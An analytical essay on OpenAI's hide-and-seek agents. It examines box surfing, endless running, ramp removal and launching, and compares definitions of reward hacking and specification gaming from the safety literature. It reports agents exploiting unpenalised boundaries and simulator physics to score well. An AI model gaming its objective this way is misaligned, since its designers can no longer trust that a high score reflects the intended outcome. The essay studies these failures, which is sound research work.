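The simplest rule against self-propulsion off the ground would switch off an agent's push whenever it is not touching the floor. This would stop surfing, but it would also stop seekers from pushing themselves up a ramp, so they would have to coast. To reach the top of a 30-degree ramp 1 meter high, a seeker would need to hit the bottom at about 5.2 m/s, if the impact removes the part of its velocity directed into the slope. Without friction, that takes a run-up of only about 0.9 meters, so stage 3 might still emerge. But a seeker could no longer correct its course on the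 slope, and one that stopped on top of a box would be stuck there until the end of the episode.

If the designers let agents push whenever they touch a surface, agents can climb normally, but a seeker can also surf, because it is touching the box.

A proper correction would apply an equal and opposite push to whatever the agent is standing on. This would change nothing on the floor, which doesn't move. If the seeker is standing on a box it is holding, the two pushes cancel and the box stays still. On a ramp, the effect depends on the ramp's weight. A seeker climbing the 30-degree slope without friction accelerates horizontally at about 6.9 m/s², which takes 69 newtons, so the ramp gets the same push in the other direction. The floor can hold a 20-kilogram ramp against about 102 newtons, so that ramp wouldn't move. An unlocked ramp lighter than about 9 kilograms would slide out from under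 the seeker, and seekers would have found it harder to learn to use.

The designers could leave the force that moves an agent unchanged but release its grab whenever it stands on the object it is holding. Only friction would then carry the box along with the seeker, and that friction is at most 0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30 newtons. The floor can resist the loaded box with up to 0.3 × 30 × 10 = 90 newtons, so the box would stay still and the seeker would slide off. Surfing would work again only if the coefficient of friction on top of the box were more than three times that of the floor.

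This is the easier fix, because grabbing is already a game rule added on top of the physics, and the change would leave dragging, climbing and launching as they were. But agents could still push themselves in midair, which is the underlying fault, and with enough training they might find another use for it.

Either repair would probably have eliminated surfing by a lone seeker, and with it the need for surf defense. The researchers could not have made the change in advance, because surfing first appeared about four days into a five-day run. They would have had to train again from the start or from a saved policy. A few more days on a large cluster would have been expensive, but losing two stages from the results would have been worse.

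The loss might not have been complete, because one seeker could ride on a box while a teammate on the floor dragged it. With the numbers above, if the passenger doesn't grip the box, friction from the floor totals 120 newtons and the 40-kilogram group accelerates at 0.75 m/s². That is well under a surfing seeker's 2 m/s² and low enough for friction to keep the passenger aboard, so it would work with real crates and people. Hiders could prevent it by locking every box, as they did against surfing. Teams of two or three seekers might therefore have reached a physically realistic version of the last two stages, if they could learn to coordinate. A run with corrected physics would have tested whether competition still produces anything unexpected, which the published experiment can't show.

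### Invention or modeling error

Outsiders disagreed about surfing from the start, sometimes within a single article. Quanta Magazine wrote that surfing "showed a more innovative use of tools than the human programmers had imagined". Danny Lange, then vice president of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, called the agents' tool use in general "incredible for AI systems" and wondered whether agents that could make tools would invent a ladder.

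Others described the tricks as rule-breaking, most bluntly in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules*, which the World Economic Forum republished from the news site TechCrunch, describes surfing more carefully in its body, as exploiting "an unintended feature of the game world". That description is accurate, but the headline is not, because no rule of the game forbade surfing. *Ready or Not* takes both views within a few hundred words, with agents "hacking the game world's physics" in the introduction and reinforcement learning finding "clever solutions" at the end. Technology Decisions sorted the tricks into genius and madness, with surfing under genius and endless running under madness, and had second thoughts about where ramp removal belonged.

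The readings of box surfing as a strategy and as a fault conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the learner and the second is about the environment. Training gave the seekers no information about how crates behave in a real room. In the only environment they had, an agent on top of a box can move it by holding on and pushing. The seekers discovered this and used it as part of a long plan. Surfing is as good a discovery about that environment as ramp use is, and the mistake was in the environment itself.

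Which reading matters more depends on what people want from the agents. Baker told Benson that agents in a much more complex world that more clearly resembles our own might "solve problems we don't yet have solutions for". Technology Decisions reports that he made similar remarks to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, describing the surprises as both a possible safety problem and a "hopeful takeaway". That hope depends on surprising solutions working outside the simulator. Lange's ladder would work there, but box surfing would not, because a robot that climbed onto a crate and took hold of it would stay where it was.

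### What the transfer tests add

In the researchers' five tests on new tasks, agents from the later stages handled objects no better than agents from the first stage. One might have expected them to do better if surfing showed inventiveness with tools.

Two of the tests involved moving objects. In one, the agent had to place boxes on marked sites. In the other, it had to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, which seems close to what hiders had been practicing. Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random networks and agents trained by count-based exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at placing boxes. At building the shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than the others but reached the same final performance.

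The researchers had seen the agents move objects precisely enough to build a shelter in the game, so the difficulty was in using that skill elsewhere. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviors seemed humanlike but that it was "not actually clear" whether the agents organized their knowledge in a humanlike way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told the magazine that such work could aim to imitate either the way evolution fits a creature to one niche or the way people and other higher animals solve problems they have never met. The hide-and-seek results look more like adaptation to one niche.

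The test results don't support the view that surfing is a fault. Fort building and ramp use, which nobody calls exploits, brought no general improvement in handling objects either. The tests give reason not to read too much ingenuity into any of the stages, but they can't distinguish the stages that rest on sound physics from surfing, which doesn't.

A more direct test would put surfing seekers, with little or no extra training, in an arena with an object they had never ridden, such as a low cylinder or a much larger box. If they rode it to the fort, they would have learned something general about how their world works. If they ignored it or fell off, surfing would look more like a routine that fits one kind of box.

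## Do these tricks count as reward hacking?

AI safety researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for behavior that scores well on an objective without doing what its designers wanted. Endless running fits both terms. Box surfing is harder to classify, because a seeker that surfs to a fort does find the hiders, which is what OpenAI rewarded seekers for. The flaw is in the simulated physics, and definitions differ on whether exploiting such a flaw counts as reward hacking.

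### Hiding outside the game

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as one way of ending up with the wrong objective. In reward hacking, the objective the designers write has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats its purpose. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might close its eyes.

Endless running works the same way. OpenAI wanted hiders to stay out of sight within the play area, but without a penalty for leaving, the score rewarded only staying out of sight. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward as a partial defense, but note that a cap wouldn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. It wouldn't have stopped the hiders either, since their score already had a maximum of 144 points and they could reach it by running away.

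*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Endless running also fits this definition.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition. It involves a fixed environment, a set of policies and two reward functions. One function is the true reward, which captures what the designers want, and the other is the proxy, which the agent is trained on. If *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) are the total rewards that a policy π can expect under each, the pair is hackable when the set contains two policies for which:

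*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. So leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable.

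In hide-and-seek, leaving out the boundary did. Suppose the true reward treats a hider outside the play area as if a seeker could see it:

| Hider | Score without a boundary penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hides in a fort for 100 of the 144 scoring steps | +56 | +56 |
| Runs off before scoring starts and stays out of sight | +144 | −144 |

The runaway gets a higher score than the fort builder but a lower true reward, so the score and the true reward form a hackable pair. The definition is for a single learner, so both hiders have to face the same seekers. In self-play the seekers keep changing, so the comparison holds only for one moment in training.

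Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. When every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Calling the hide-and-seek score hackable is therefore a weak criticism. The more important question is whether the agents actually learned a policy that the true reward ranks lower, as the runaway hiders did.

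### Finding the hiders by surfing

Box surfing lets seekers see the hiders. If the designers wanted seekers to see hiders by any means, the true reward and the score are the same for this trick, so raising the score cannot lower the true reward. Surfing is then not reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards in the same environment, keeping its transition function, which determines what happens after each action, fixed. Someone who objects that seekers shouldn't be able to move like that is instead comparing the same reward under two transition functions, the simulated one and one with correct physics.

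A reward function can express the objection. It can depend on the situation before an action, the action itself and the situation afterward, so a true reward could deduct points whenever a seeker moves a box while standing on it. Surfing would then be reward hacking. But people could still disagree about whether the designers' true reward includes this deduction, and mathematics can't settle that.

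Krakovna and colleagues define a task specification more broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so they count exploiting a simulator bug as a kind of specification gaming. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a "failure of abstraction", because the designers specified the task using false assumptions about the simulator's physics. OpenAI's designers made a similar mistake if they assumed that an agent on top of a box couldn't move it across the floor.

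But the sliding robot's designers wanted it to walk, and it didn't, whereas the surfing seeker did find the hiders. Surfing therefore seems to fit Krakovna and colleagues' account of simulator bugs but not their one-sentence definition, which requires that the agent miss the intended outcome.

Perhaps the intended outcome was skills relevant to humans rather than good play, since OpenAI ran the game to see whether competition would produce such skills. Baker and colleagues think the agents needed so much experience because the rewards "are not directly aligned with the resulting behavior". Judged by the purpose of the experiment, the whole game score is a proxy, and surfing raised it without producing a skill that works outside the simulator.

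This reading makes surfing a case of specification gaming, but it is far too broad. It would also include the running and chasing in stage 1, when agents earned points without using any tools, and nobody would call that specification gaming. It seems better to judge the agents by the game's objective and to judge the experiment separately.

Amodei and colleagues would probably count surfing as reward hacking, even though they introduce the problem as one of wrong objectives. They imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in its reward function and uses it to get an enormous reward. From the agent's point of view, they write, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Surfing differs from this example because it doesn't corrupt the reward itself. But in the same discussion, they mention agents that win video games by exploiting glitches. This is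 close to surfing, since the designers want the agent to win and only the method is suspect.

None of the hide-and-seek tricks is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the stored score. The agents changed who could see whom, and the game scored the result correctly.

### Faults in the reward and faults in the environment

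Baker and colleagues call the tricks "unwanted behaviors", citing Amodei and colleagues and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about programs that evolve solutions by copying, varying and selecting candidates. They put some under "misspecified fitness functions", where the score used for selection doesn't match what the researcher wants, and others under "unintended debugging", where evolution exploits unknown bugs in software or hardware.

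Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in the 1990s, ran into both problems. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over. The simulator modeled the fall correctly, but the score was flawed because it counted speed from falling. When he tried to evolve jumping, creatures learned to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the simulator's collision code and threw them into the air.

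One can tell the two apart by imagining the same behavior in a correctly simulated world with the same scoring rule. The fault is in the reward if the behavior still scores well there, and in the environment if it stops working. A falling creature would still be fast and a hider running behind a box would still be out of sight, so both exploit the reward. The creature that knocks its corners together would stay on the ground and the surfing seeker would not move, so both exploit the environment.

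The way designers fix an exploit doesn't reliably show whether the fault was in the reward or the environment, because they can often fix either kind of fault by changing either one. OpenAI discouraged endless running with a penalty, but walls around every arena would also have stopped it. Sims still rewarded speed, but dealt with the falling creatures by letting them settle before he measured it. OpenAI could have discouraged surfing with a penalty for riding boxes, without changing the physics.

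The distinction between a flaw in the simulator and a flaw in the reward is sometimes unclear. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but the mistake was in the physics model. Because that model also supplied the score, the score was wrong too. Physics and score are more separate in hide-and-seek, where the score depends on lines of sight and not directly on forces.

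### Ramp removal and launching

Hiders who force a ramp through a wall exploit the environment, because a correctly simulated wall would stop the ramp. They still hide where the designers wanted them to, and the score for hiding is accurate.

If agents drag the ramp across an open boundary instead, the simulator is working correctly. The reward is flawed only if the designers wanted ramps to stay in the play area. They evidently did in the simpler quadrant game, because they penalized agents for taking objects outside, but their intention in the main game is less clear.

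Launching may not involve any fault. A seeker that gets a view over a wall is doing what its reward was meant to encourage, and a ramp may be enough to explain how it got there. If the launch depends on a simulator error, the most similar case in Lehman and colleagues' collection involves soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, which let their undersides sink into the ground between steps. The engine then pushed them back out, and they used this free energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers responded by adding damping, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

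Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) define loopholes more by rules than by outcomes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, they train language models in simulated regulatory systems and define a loophole strategy as one that complies with the current rules while exploiting "underspecified or unintended aspects of the rule system". Endless running was a loophole in this sense until OpenAI penalized it. Surfing also qualifies if the rules for moving and grabbing count as part of the rule system, because it combines them in a way the designers didn't intend.

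Forcing a ramp through a wall probably doesn't count as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues separately tested whether their models were exploiting the simulator's preferences instead of the regulations, and treated evidence against this as support for their results. They want to find weaknesses in rules, and a weakness in the simulator would interfere with that.

### Worse than before

Most of these definitions don't specify how badly an agent has to do before its behavior counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), set a threshold by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback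 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

The difference shows up under a stricter view of surfing, which assumes that the true reward ignores any sighting a seeker gains by riding a box. The hypothetical seekers below each get +1 for a step with a hider in view and −1 for any other scoring step.

| Seeker | Ordinary sightings | Sightings from riding | Score | True reward |
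|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches a few hiders outside their fort | 10 steps | 0 | −124 | −124 |
| B: catches them more often | 20 steps | 0 | −104 | −104 |
| C: catches as many as A, then surfs | 10 steps | 60 steps | −4 | −124 |

C has a higher score than B but a lower true reward, so the two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Let A be the base policy. It never rides, so its score and true reward are identical and perfectly correlated. C earns as much true reward as A, so it isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If C went straight for a box and missed the hiders that A catches, its true reward would fall to −144 and it would count as reward hacking. By this definition, surfing is a problem only when it displaces legitimate play.

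The next table assumes the more lenient true reward, under which the designers wanted hiders to hide inside the play area and seekers to find them by any means. The base policy comes from agents that had not yet learned the trick.

| Definition | Endless running | Box surfing | Ramp through a wall | Launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Probably | Only with a simulator error |
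| Krakovna and colleagues, one-sentence definition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues, including simulator bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a simulator error |
| Skalse and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Correlated Proxies* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Until penalized | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |

The main disagreement is over whether exploiting environment faults counts as reward hacking. Counting it makes sense for someone training an agent to work in the real world, since a robot that had learned to rely on surfing would fail there. But "reward hacking" is a misleading name for the problem, and "environment exploit" describes surfing more accurately, because making the robot's training more realistic would require better physics rather than a corrected reward.

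### How safety researchers cite the case

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. The post that introduced the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls the category "somewhat vague" but limits it to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the list, includes hide-and-seek. The entry quotes OpenAI's captions for all four tricks and attributes them to Baker and colleagues. It introduces the tricks as ways to "exploit the physics simulator", but OpenAI's caption for endless running shows that this is wrong for that trick.

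The list handles a similar case better in its entry on simulated football. A player who is supposed to score against a lone goalkeeper instead kicks the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper has to throw it back in, which leaves the player a clear shot. The entry doesn't attribute this to the simulator. The entry on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* includes a warning that an apparent flaw may be an intentional feature, and ramp launching could use a similar one.

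Of the three tricks, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites only surfing. It gives "wiggling" up walls and "surfing" on boxes as examples of simulated robots that exploit bugs to move in physically impossible ways. The movement is impossible, but "bugs" describes surfing poorly, because the move and grab actions in hide-and-seek did what the designers had programmed them to do. The wall-climbing robots come from the video game NERO and did exploit a bug in its engine, according to Lehman and colleagues.

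CSET also chose a debatable example of specification gaming from hide-and-seek, although endless running was a clear one. Endless running would have fitted better beside the brief's other example, a boat that loops around a harbor collecting points instead of finishing its race, because in both cases the agent exploits what the score leaves out.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) and a recent paper by Liu and colleagues summarize earlier work on reward hacking without mentioning hide-and-seek. Both cite work by Amodei and colleagues and by Skalse and colleagues, then focus on language models. The hide-and-seek case is still told mainly as an anecdote, most recently in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, which retells how agents ran endlessly and removed ramps.
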